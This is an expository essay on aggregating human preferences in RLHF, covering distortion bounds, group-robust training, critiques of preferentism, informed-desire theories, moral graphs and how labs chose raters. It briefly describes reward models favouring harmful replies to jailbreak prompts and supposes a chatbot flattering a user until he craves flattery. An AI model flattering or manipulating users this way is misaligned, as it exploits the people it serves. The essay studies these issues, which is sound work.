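Even if no pooled score can satisfy everyone, it might still lead to a system that serves people well on average. Gölz and colleagues measure how far RLHF can fall short of this. They give each user a *utility* between 0 and 1 for each answer, meaning how good that answer is for that user. A method's *distortion* is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

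$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any system could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the system the method produces}}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get half of what they could have had.

Users in this model follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

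$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users there are. They also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, provided the developer puts no limit on how far training may move the system from its starting point.

| β | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
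|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable, because the share of mistakes helps show how strongly users prefer one answer to another. When choices are noisy, people make more mistakes about small differences than about large ones. A user who never makes mistakes chooses the same way whether her preference is slight or strong.

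The students from the earlier example can show where the lower limit comes from. Take β = 5, and suppose that a fifth of the students value a reply about the grant at 1 and every other reply at 0. The rest value the grant reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The students who need the grant almost always choose the reply about it, and the others choose it about 38% of the time, since they barely mind. Altogether it wins

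$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

of its comparisons. The other replies are worth the same as one another to every student, so comparisons among them also split evenly. Every pair in the data therefore looks like a coin toss, and no method could pick out the grant reply. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for any other reply.

*Nash learning from human feedback* does reach the lower limit. It uses no scores, and trains the system until no rival way of answering would win more than half of the comparisons against it. When preferences form a cycle, the trained system varies its answers. Preferences among the three poems don't form a cycle, so the system would produce A every time. The experienced readers would always get the poem they like least, even though the method has a good guarantee for the average.

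In practice, RLHF limits how far the system may drift, and Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion can then be much worse, growing exponentially with β. In their example, almost all the comparisons involve an answer that the system rarely gives. The scores fit those comparisons well and the rest badly, but the system then has to choose between the answers whose scores fit badly.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traced this exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that users compared and the answers the system gives before training. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the earlier one. The 2026 paper analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary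 concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. A developer who reuses comparisons of an older model's answers would have more reason to worry than one who collects new comparisons for each model.

### A good average and a badly served group

These are worst cases, and an experiment with coffee gives an idea of more ordinary ones. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used a survey of people who had rated four coffees. They turned the ratings of 3,369 people into simulated comparisons, one per person. They trained several methods on some of the people and used the others' ratings to check how satisfied each group would be. They then compared each group's result with the best fixed mix of coffees for that group.

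Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix, did almost perfectly for the whole population, with a ratio of 1.005. For whichever group fared worst, the average ratio was 1.28, so its own best mix would have given it 28% more utility. Serving all four coffees equally often did better for the worst-off group, with a ratio of 1.12. Women, people aged 45 and over, and people who rated their own coffee expertise at four or lower had the most to gain from separate treatment. When the researchers let Nash learning move further from an equal mix, it did better for the population and worse for these three groups.

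Brodkey and colleagues chose the three groups partly because their preferences ran against the population's, so the result doesn't describe a typical group. But it shows that a developer who checks only average satisfaction could miss a loss of this size. Pooling also has advantages. In a second study, a language model playing various characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. Giving all six equally often was much worse (1.74) than Nash learning (1.36), largely because it meant giving a false explanation a third of the time.

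### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. They tested this on comparisons that recorded either which reply was more helpful or which was less harmful, without telling the model which standard each comparison used. In one version, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% with both, which showed that something hidden from the model was affecting the ratings.

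They also tried the method on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each reply by the low end of its range did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, since the same model scored the harmful reply higher for 32% of the prompts when it used the average.

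Judging every answer by its lowest likely score nearly gives a veto to whoever dislikes it most. That caution is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, but a developer who applied it to poetry would lose most poems that anyone feels strongly about. The range of likely scores also does not show who disagrees or why, so someone still has to read the disputed answers to find out.

### Separate models for groups or individuals

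With a separate reward model for each group, less experienced readers would get A, experienced readers would get B, and everyone would have their first choice. But groups can overlap, since the same person may be over 45, a woman and new to coffee. Training a model for every combination of ten such traits could require 1,024 models, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns one system for all the groups. The data it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, although small groups need more. In the coffee study, the method reduced the worst group's ratio from 1.28 to 1.08.

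The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Users may not want to reveal this, and the chatbot comparisons Prolific collected suggest that age, country and education do little to predict what one person will choose. Models for individuals don't need groups. To work with a handful of ratings per person, they usually assume that each person's preferences are a different mixture of a few common ones. Ghafouri and colleagues would add that a personal model is useful only if the person's ratings express stable preferences.

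Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that personalisation will narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think. And personalisation can't settle disputes about what a chatbot should do for anyone, such as whether to explain how to open a stranger's front door.

Halpern and colleagues have proposed a method that doesn't require sorting raters into groups or knowing who they are. It learns a small set of reward models such that, for each pair of answers, the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of raters who chose it. A system that picked one of these models at random for each request might write poem A 60% of the time and poem B 40%. It would serve both tastes, but an experienced reader would still get her least favourite poem more often than not.

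### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) keeps one system for everybody but trains it to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In a small test, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, and the trained model wrote text that was both. Those wishes are easy to combine, but the groups' favourites among the three poems conflict. Suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. A scores 0 with the experienced readers, C scores 0 with the others, and B scores at least 1 with each group, so the method would choose B if it had to pick a single poem.

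It would also choose B if the experienced readers were only 1% of the population, and the other 99% would lose their first choice for the sake of that 1%. Whether that is fair depends on how much the small group stands to lose. Most people would accept it for the sake of students who need the Pell Grant, but they might not for a taste in poems. A developer who sees only people's choices can't distinguish the two cases.

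A related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the largest training error of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that the other groups may then do much worse than they could, because the method takes only the largest error into account. The group with the largest error may not even be badly served. If its members guessed on most pairs, no system could predict their choices well, and training would keep adjusting the model to fit preferences they do not have.

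## Whether what people prefer is what they value

A reward model that predicts a rater's preferences very well could still be a poor guide to the values she would use to criticise those preferences. This could happen even if the developer avoided pooling by giving every rater her own model, and repeated questions to check that her preferences are stable.

### Where stable preferences go wrong

Consider a student who wants to learn to write. Every evening she asks a chatbot for help with an essay, and every evening she prefers the reply that writes it for her to the one that asks what she wants to argue. Economists would explain this by *present bias*, the extra weight people give to whatever is happening now. Suppose that writing the essay herself would cost her 6 units of effort tonight and be worth 10 to her next month, and that she counts anything later than tonight at half its value.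 Tonight, writing it herself is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 - 6 = -1$$

so she takes the ready-made essay. A week beforehand, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, and writing it herself is worth

$$0.5 \times (10 - 6) = 2$$

Someone who plans one thing and chooses another in the same way every week would pass a consistency test on both answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that a system trained on choices made in the moment will reproduce people's lapses of self-control, as apps built for endless scrolling already do. But people's plans don't always reflect their values better than their choices do. Someone who plans every Sunday to read improving books, then happily reads thrillers all week, may learn more about her values from what she reads than from what she planned.

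People's preferences can also differ from their values when they don't know the facts. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. A rater who wants her money to save as many children as possible may make this mistake, and so favour a reply that recommends giving to a routine vaccination programme over one that recommends a less familiar charity. She might choose the other reply if she knew the figures.

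People also come to prefer what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called this an *adaptive preference* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't notice his taste changing, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned that she dislikes grapes will still dislike them when she can reach them, but an adapted preference may reverse as soon as the options improve.

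The economist Amartya Sen saw that people's reports about their own lives are unreliable when they have grown used to hardship. In 1985 he discussed a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water, but showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. She and Sen concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. Chatbot ratings could mislead in the same way. For example, a woman whose doctors have always dismissed her symptoms may give five stars to a curt reply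 about them.

Outsiders can easily mistake a sensible choice among bad options for an adapted preference. Kazeev and Phan discuss *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in Arab countries. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people there commonly get jobs this way. Kazeev and Phan present this as evidence of what majorities value, but someone can know that a practice is common, and even use it, while wishing it would end. Their better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

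Finally, many preferences are about how other people should live. Kazeev and Phan report that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. A father who thinks so may prefer a reply that tells him to smack his son. His rating may accurately express his values, but it is poor evidence of what is good for the boy. Ignoring every preference about other people would not solve this, because it would also exclude a parent's wish for a child to be happy.

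### The case against preferentism

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the view, which they call *preferentist*, that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences. They divide this view into four theses and think most alignment work assumes at least two of them.

| Preferentist thesis | Main objections |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a single score can represent those preferences | People rely on shortcuts, and can't always weigh their values on one scale |
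| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable |
| A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible | Preferences change, conflict across situations, and may be ones nobody should act on |
| A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible | The total may not match people's welfare or what is right, and nobody agrees how to compare one person's preferences with another's |

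Critics of treating preferences as a description of values mainly object that a preference only ranks two options, without giving the reason. Suppose two raters both prefer a chatbot reply that tells a novelist frankly that his book is dull. One values honesty and the other enjoys seeing writers humbled. If the next novelist's book is excellent, the first rater will want the chatbot to praise it and the second may not. A developer who knew only their first choice could not predict this difference. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a similar point about reasons that link one value to another. Someone may want to stay healthy to be there for her children, and a ranking of outcomes has no natural place to record that.

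Even someone who knows her reasons may be unable to rank her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person may find neither better, and yet not find them equal. Philosophers have a test for this, the small-improvement argument. Raise the salary in the second country slightly. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the raise would settle the matter. In terms of scores, with *D* for the democracy, *W* for the wealthier country and *W*⁺ for the same country with the raise,

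$$s_D = s_W \ \text{ and } \ s_{W^+} > s_W \quad\text{imply}\quad s_{W^+} > s_D$$

If she prefers *W*⁺ to *W* but still can't choose between *W*⁺ and *D*, no set of scores can represent her preferences. A "no preference" button would not reveal this, because she would also press it for an exact tie.

A preferentist could reply that scores only need to be good enough to guide a system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks. People buying groceries usually know how to weigh quality against price, and a reward model can learn how they do it. The objection applies mainly to assistants that help with a large part of someone's life, where the person may never have weighed the conflicting values against each other.

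They also argue that developers misdescribe what raters do. A rater asked which reply follows the instructions better is judging how good each one is as a reply of that kind. She might find opera tedious and still recognize which of two summaries of *Tosca* is clearer. For ratings like these, it doesn't matter much whether her preferences match her values. The developer needs her to judge well by the standard in the question, and someone has to justify using that standard.

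Researchers seldom explain what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% figure is partly a result of how they searched. They started from four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and looked for papers that cited them, so they were likely to find work on learning from preferences. The 79% figure is more surprising, because they had left out papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Some of their other findings are less reliable. For example, they report that 53% of the papers treated values as unchanging, but two people reading the same paper agreed on this only 51% of the time.

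### Standards that fit a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, as a driver should follow the rules of the road. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from what people expect of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants, or to know the best option when the options can't be ranked. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request, and won't help one person harm another. It might still write the student's essay, but would first remind her that she had wanted to learn.

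The people a system affects should agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but copyright holders might deserve a veto because they would be harmed. Where people can't agree, a developer could use the standards they would accept if they bargained, or let them run separate systems, as long as none of the systems does much harm to anyone else.

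In practice, a developer would probably still learn what good assistance looks like from ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, since they regard preferences as evidence about values and object only to making preferences the target. The two approaches differ when ratings conflict with the standard of good assistance. If raters keep rewarding flattery, a preferentist has a reason to supply it, while someone training a system to be a good assistant has a reason to discount those ratings. But the proposal requires knowing what people would agree to, which depends on how well informed and fair-minded they are assumed to be when they bargain.

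Kazeev and Phan object that people may agree on something bad. Everyone in a discussion might accept bribery, for example, and the fairness of the discussion would then make bribery seem respectable. They argue that even preferences that are coherent, shared and not regretted often damage the societies that hold them. In their view, AI systems should therefore aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers could follow local preferences on everything else, such as whether career advice puts the individual or the family first.

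Kazeev and Phan chose these four requirements because each can be checked without relying on people's preferences. One can check an answer's accuracy against the facts and the competence of advice against its results. A developer can check honesty by comparing what a model asserts with the probabilities it assigns internally. One can check lawfulness by asking whether officials apply the rules predictably and to everyone.

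Kazeev and Phan's four requirements, that a chatbot be accurate, honest, competent and lawful, work well when someone prefers a false answer, but less well in the cases that trouble them most. They want to stop chatbots from endorsing caste segregation, yet a chatbot could meet all four requirements while helping a family find a bride of their own caste. Smacking children at home is also still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. To refuse in such cases, a developer would need a principle about equality or about children, and Kazeev and Phan concede that there is no outside check on substantive values of this sort, such as views on gender roles. They show that coherent preferences aren't enough, but they need more than their four requirements to say which preferences are bad.

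### Felt attraction as the measure of value

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, John Wentworth (2025) distrusts the standards more than the preferences. He argues that people discover their values by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy" or fill them with longing. His examples include a great night of dancing, and sitting alone on a balcony watching the city. He uses "goodness" to mean whatever a culture tells people they should value. Children learn from parents and teachers that it is good to share and to obey, and some of these lessons mainly make children easier to manage.

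People can disapprove of their own preferences for a lifetime. Many societies have taught gay men that their attraction to men is wrong. This rarely removed the attraction, but it often made the men ashamed. On Wentworth's view, a man in such a society who criticised his own desires would be repeating what others had told him, and his criticism would be a poor guide to his values. This is a serious challenge to anyone who infers people's values from their criticism of their own preferences.

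Wentworth doesn't recommend acting on every impulse, and gives the example of an imaginary man called Albert who does so and ends up broke, friendless or in prison. Wentworth thinks people should consider what will satisfy their values in the long run, and keep the parts of conventional goodness that help. A follow-up post, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), repeats that people can have the good parts of conventional goodness without most of the rest. One reader reasonably asked how anyone can tell which parts are good.

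The strongest reply to the original post was that social feedback also shapes what attracts people. One reader imagined a 12-year-old girl who loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because older teenagers and celebrities wear them. Her enthusiasm is real, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth agreed that the style is one of her values if it attracts her in itself, but not if she only wants people to like her. But this means that people can come to be attracted to what they were once taught was good, so they can't separate attraction from learned ideas of goodness just by noticing how they feel.

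The same concession causes trouble when a system can change what people find attractive. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user until he craves flattery. On Wentworth's definition, flattery is now one of his values, and the chatbot satisfies it. Wentworth compares such changes to heroin and says that a person has good reason to avoid them beforehand, but no particular reason to undo them afterwards. Many addicts would disagree. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves his drug and also wants to be rid of the craving. Wentworth could say that the addict longs for a life without heroin more than he longs for heroin, but that may not be true while he is craving it.

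Another reader values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of shopping for one. He would still go, and would presumably think less of himself if he didn't. Felt attraction would be a good predictor of what he will enjoy but a poor one of what he will be ashamed of, and a developer would want to know both. Wentworth is right that shame can come from other people's prejudices, but that is a reason to examine each case. The gay man might stop feeling ashamed if he learned that the attraction harms nobody, whereas the reader's annoyance gives him no reason to think that his friend doesn't need the groceries.

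### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers have tried to correct people's preferences without appealing to any outside standard. They define what is good for someone as what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a person should bring all the relevant available information to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and see which of her desires survive. He called this *cognitive psychotherapy*. A woman who has hated all dogs since one bit her might stop hating them if she often reminded herself how rarely they bite.

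Peter Railton added an important step in 1986. His account goes as follows:

1. Start with a person and her present desires.
2. Imagine that she has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation, and makes no mistakes in reasoning.
3. Ask what this informed self would want her actual self to want, given the position the actual self is in.
4. Whatever the answer is, that is what is good for her.

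Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want because the informed self's own wants may not suit that person. An all-knowing Lonnie would not need a doctor, but would want the real Lonnie to see one.

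Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe attempts to build AI systems that estimate what a user would prefer if she had better information. This approach works well when the user is uninformed. It might also help with temptation, if a student writes better after picturing the exam she will have to sit without a chatbot. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it can handle real changes in what a person values. Someone who takes up religion, or resigns herself to poverty, may know exactly as much as before, so more information would not show whether to follow her old outlook or her new one.

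Another problem is deciding which information is relevant and how vividly to imagine it. Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that someone who pictured the insides of her fellow diners vividly enough might lose all wish to eat with them. That would hardly show that eating with friends is bad for her. Edelman and colleagues conclude that anyone who applies the idea of full information has to bring in outside judgements about which influences on a person's desires are healthy.

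David Sobel raised a deeper difficulty in 1994. To compare two lives, the informed self would have to know what living each one is like. For some people, part of being Amish is never having known another way of life, and nobody can experience that while also knowing life in a modern city. The informed self might instead live the lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. She could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say why anyone should trust her judgement after such a shock.

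Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if one mind could hold all these experiences, they could change a person's character so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept her informed self's advice. Sobel suggested that the informed self might see her ordinary life as people now see life with severe brain damage, and want it to end. She would be fully informed, but she might no longer care about the things that make life worth living for the actual person.

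One option is to drop the requirement of full information and correct one mistake at a time. Lonnie needs to learn only one fact, and he will recognise the advice as good once he has learned it. The person stays the same throughout and can judge for herself whether each change is an improvement. This approach would not give a complete theory of what is good for someone or help much in choosing between whole lives, but a developer seldom needs either to find out which of two replies served a user better. Adaptive preferences are the hardest case for this approach, because the person may reject the correction for the same reason she adapted. If a widow in Singur had come to think it improper to complain, a doctor's report might not have changed her answer.

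### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) turned the idea of step-by-step improvement into a procedure. They define values as criteria people use in choosing that are more than a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open, but only as a means. If she also wants it to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, that criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

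The study's 500 participants were Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions for a chatbot to answer: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and one about weapons at the Capitol riot of January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in responding. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what lay behind the slogan, or about a time when the person had acted on that belief. It then summarised the result on a card. One person's card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another's about finding older people she could learn from.

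Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because it makes clear what was really important about the other or balances that value against something else. When most participants said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

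To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose participants judge that A improves on both B and C, and that D improves on A. Give each value a starting score of 1, and let it pass on 85% of its score to the value that improves on it:

$$B = C = 1, \qquad A = 1 + 0.85 \times 2 = 2.7, \qquad D = 1 + 0.85 \times 2.7 \approx 3.3$$

D ranks first, although only one arrow points to it and two point to A. This ranking makes sense if people who consider D wiser than A, and A wiser than B, would also consider D wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for that assumption over a single step, but say it needs more research.

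About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. After seeing their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% also agreed that theirs had a fair place in the graph. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first message sounded ideological were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else.

These results show that people accepted the values on the cards, but not that they already held those values. Someone who has just had a sympathetic conversation may approve a well-written summary that goes beyond anything she thought before. Edelman and colleagues later warned of this problem in other methods, noting that after a long exchange with an AI model, it is hard to tell a user's own views from suggestions she has simply accepted. The stories carry a similar risk, because GPT-4 wrote them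 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this effect by having GPT-4 write a second story in which someone makes the opposite change, and checking whether readers call that wiser too.

They also hoped the graph would reveal expertise without anyone choosing the experts, much as Mill trusted people who had known both pleasures. The abortion question offers some evidence of this. In the 60 conversations they identified with participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements. But it appeared in only 22% of those conversations, or about 13, and it is only one value on one question.

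Participants were about as likely to approve of a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are so agreeable that they fit almost any question, which would make them less useful for deciding between two replies.

The three researchers have since joined Zhi-Xuan, Franklin and others in calling for "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind a value and how it relates to other values. Edelman and colleagues use the moral graph as their main example, and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and wanted to know whether users would prefer it. If they are right about the difference between preferences and values, that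 comparison could not show whether the model served its users better. The student would probably still prefer a chatbot that wrote her essays, so it would be more useful to ask her at the end of the year which chatbot she was glad to have had.

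## Whose ratings a system should learn from

Suppose a chatbot jokes about a senator's weight, and the company behind it wants to know whether the reply is harmful. It could ask its own staff, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, a thousand randomly chosen adults, or people who were bullied about their weight at school. These groups may well disagree, and whose answer should count depends on what the company wants the answers for.

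### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of replies. A rater should answer as the designers would, and if she gets one wrong, they have no reason not to overrule her. Under *evidence*, raters know something the designers don't, such as whether a kind of joke makes eating disorders worse, or what some community thinks of it. Under *authority*, the raters' answer gives the designers a reason to change the system because of who the raters are, even if their answer is no more likely to be correct than anyone else's.

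A single contractor has no authority of this kind. Coyne thinks a group of raters could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by them, which would make them a sort of small legislature.

Each job calls for different people, questions and arithmetic.

| Job | Whom to choose | What to ask | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine answers |
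|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Usually | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | No | Record the share who say yes |
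| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to say this?" | No | By a rule that is fair to those who lose, often majority vote |

Even on factual questions, raters can agree because they share a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may give correlated answers, so that a company has fewer independent opinions than it has paid for. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then *n* raters are worth only

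$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine, and no number of raters is ever worth more than ten.

A company can combine some of these jobs but not others. A company that dismisses raters who disagree with it can't also claim that the rest speak for the public. But it can want its raters to follow the medical evidence wherever it leads, in which case it should hire people who understand that evidence, whether or not they think like its staff.

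### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text and rank answers that the researchers had already judged, looking for at least 75% agreement on both tasks. Coyne treats this as a clear case of extension.

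The screening may have mattered less than it seems. To check their results, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same agencies without screening them. This group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors. If the screening had selected people who judged as the researchers did, the screened group should have agreed more, although the two groups may not have judged equally difficult material.

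In borderline cases, the instructions also told contractors to choose the answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. This asked for their own preferences, even though OpenAI had hired them for agreeing with somebody else's. Coyne calls the likely result *fragmentation*: some raters guess what the company wants, others apply their own standard, and the reward model learns from a mixture of the two. OpenAI also wanted raters who knew about particular groups. It couldn't legally hire people by race or religion, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

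Anthropic took almost the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, guessing that such people would also judge well. They didn't filter anyone for agreement, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

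Coyne classes this as evidence, since Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But when they first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Each worker also compared replies within their own conversation, so there was no majority vote on any pair, and one person's mistake went straight into the data. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, though they could have found this out by clicking the links. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but nobody expected the workers to check facts.

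The 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic wanted to learn from the ratings. If it wanted to know whether answers were accurate, this much disagreement means that somebody was often wrong. If it wanted to know what ordinary Americans find helpful, there is no reason to expect them to agree with researchers at an AI company.

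### Juries that moderators choose

Both companies trained on whatever mixture of people they happened to hire. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed choosing the mixture deliberately. Their system decides whether an online comment is toxic. It first learns from a large set of ratings how each rater tends to judge. A website's operator then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median jury's verdict, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the result.

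Gordon and colleagues had moderators from Reddit and Discord design juries, and analysed 16 of them. Of the people who had rated the original data, 74% were white. The moderators gave non-white jurors about nine of the twelve seats, 2.9 times their share of the original raters. On average, the new juries reversed 13.6% of a standard toxicity classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that raters had disagreed about. Some of these reversals may not be due to the jury's makeup, because the jury system also predicted the original raters' average better than the standard classifier did. A fairer comparison would run the jury system twice, once with the moderators' jury and once with a jury that matched the original raters.

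Coyne presents jury learning as an example of authority because it concerns who should decide. But it fits his description poorly, since he requires a random or representative group and the juries that moderators chose were neither. Seven moderators said they had given seats to groups with relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to treat jurors as evidence rather than as authorities. Three had considered which groups would label as toxic what others find toxic. If a moderator chooses jurors for their expected verdict, the moderator is still making the real decision.

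The jurors never see the comment, hear one another's arguments or know that they are serving. A court's jury has some claim to obedience because its members take responsibility for a particular case, whereas a prediction of what twelve people would have clicked is at best good evidence of their opinion. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fill a jury with racists. They recommend that websites publish the composition of their juries so that people can object, as American lawyers can when the other side strikes jurors for a forbidden reason such as race. Websites can do this because the method makes each jury's composition explicit, which is its great advantage.

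### Experts, written rules and public consultation

By 2026, developers were paying for far more expertise. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how Surge, a company that supplies human feedback to the leading labs, has poets and other published writers compare poems side by side. These poets may know more about verse than any engineer, but Surge decides which poets to hire, how to word the instructions and whose choices count for more. Nick Heiner, who runs part of Surge's training work, says the result therefore also reflects the taste of the people managing the project.

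Experts also write the standards. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), describes Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI. The company Mercor hired her to write questions that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a long list of criteria that made the answer ideal. Her managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. A rater in her position can't imitate designers she knows nothing about, so she can only follow the instructions and rely on her own idea of good writing. She may not know which of these the client is paying for.

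Developers now put many of their designers' own judgements in writing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic began replacing crowdworkers' judgements of harm with a list of principles that an AI model applied. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for its chatbot Claude. Anthropic calls this document the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and has Claude use it to rank possible responses, which can then serve as training data. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from many parts of the company approve the final changes.

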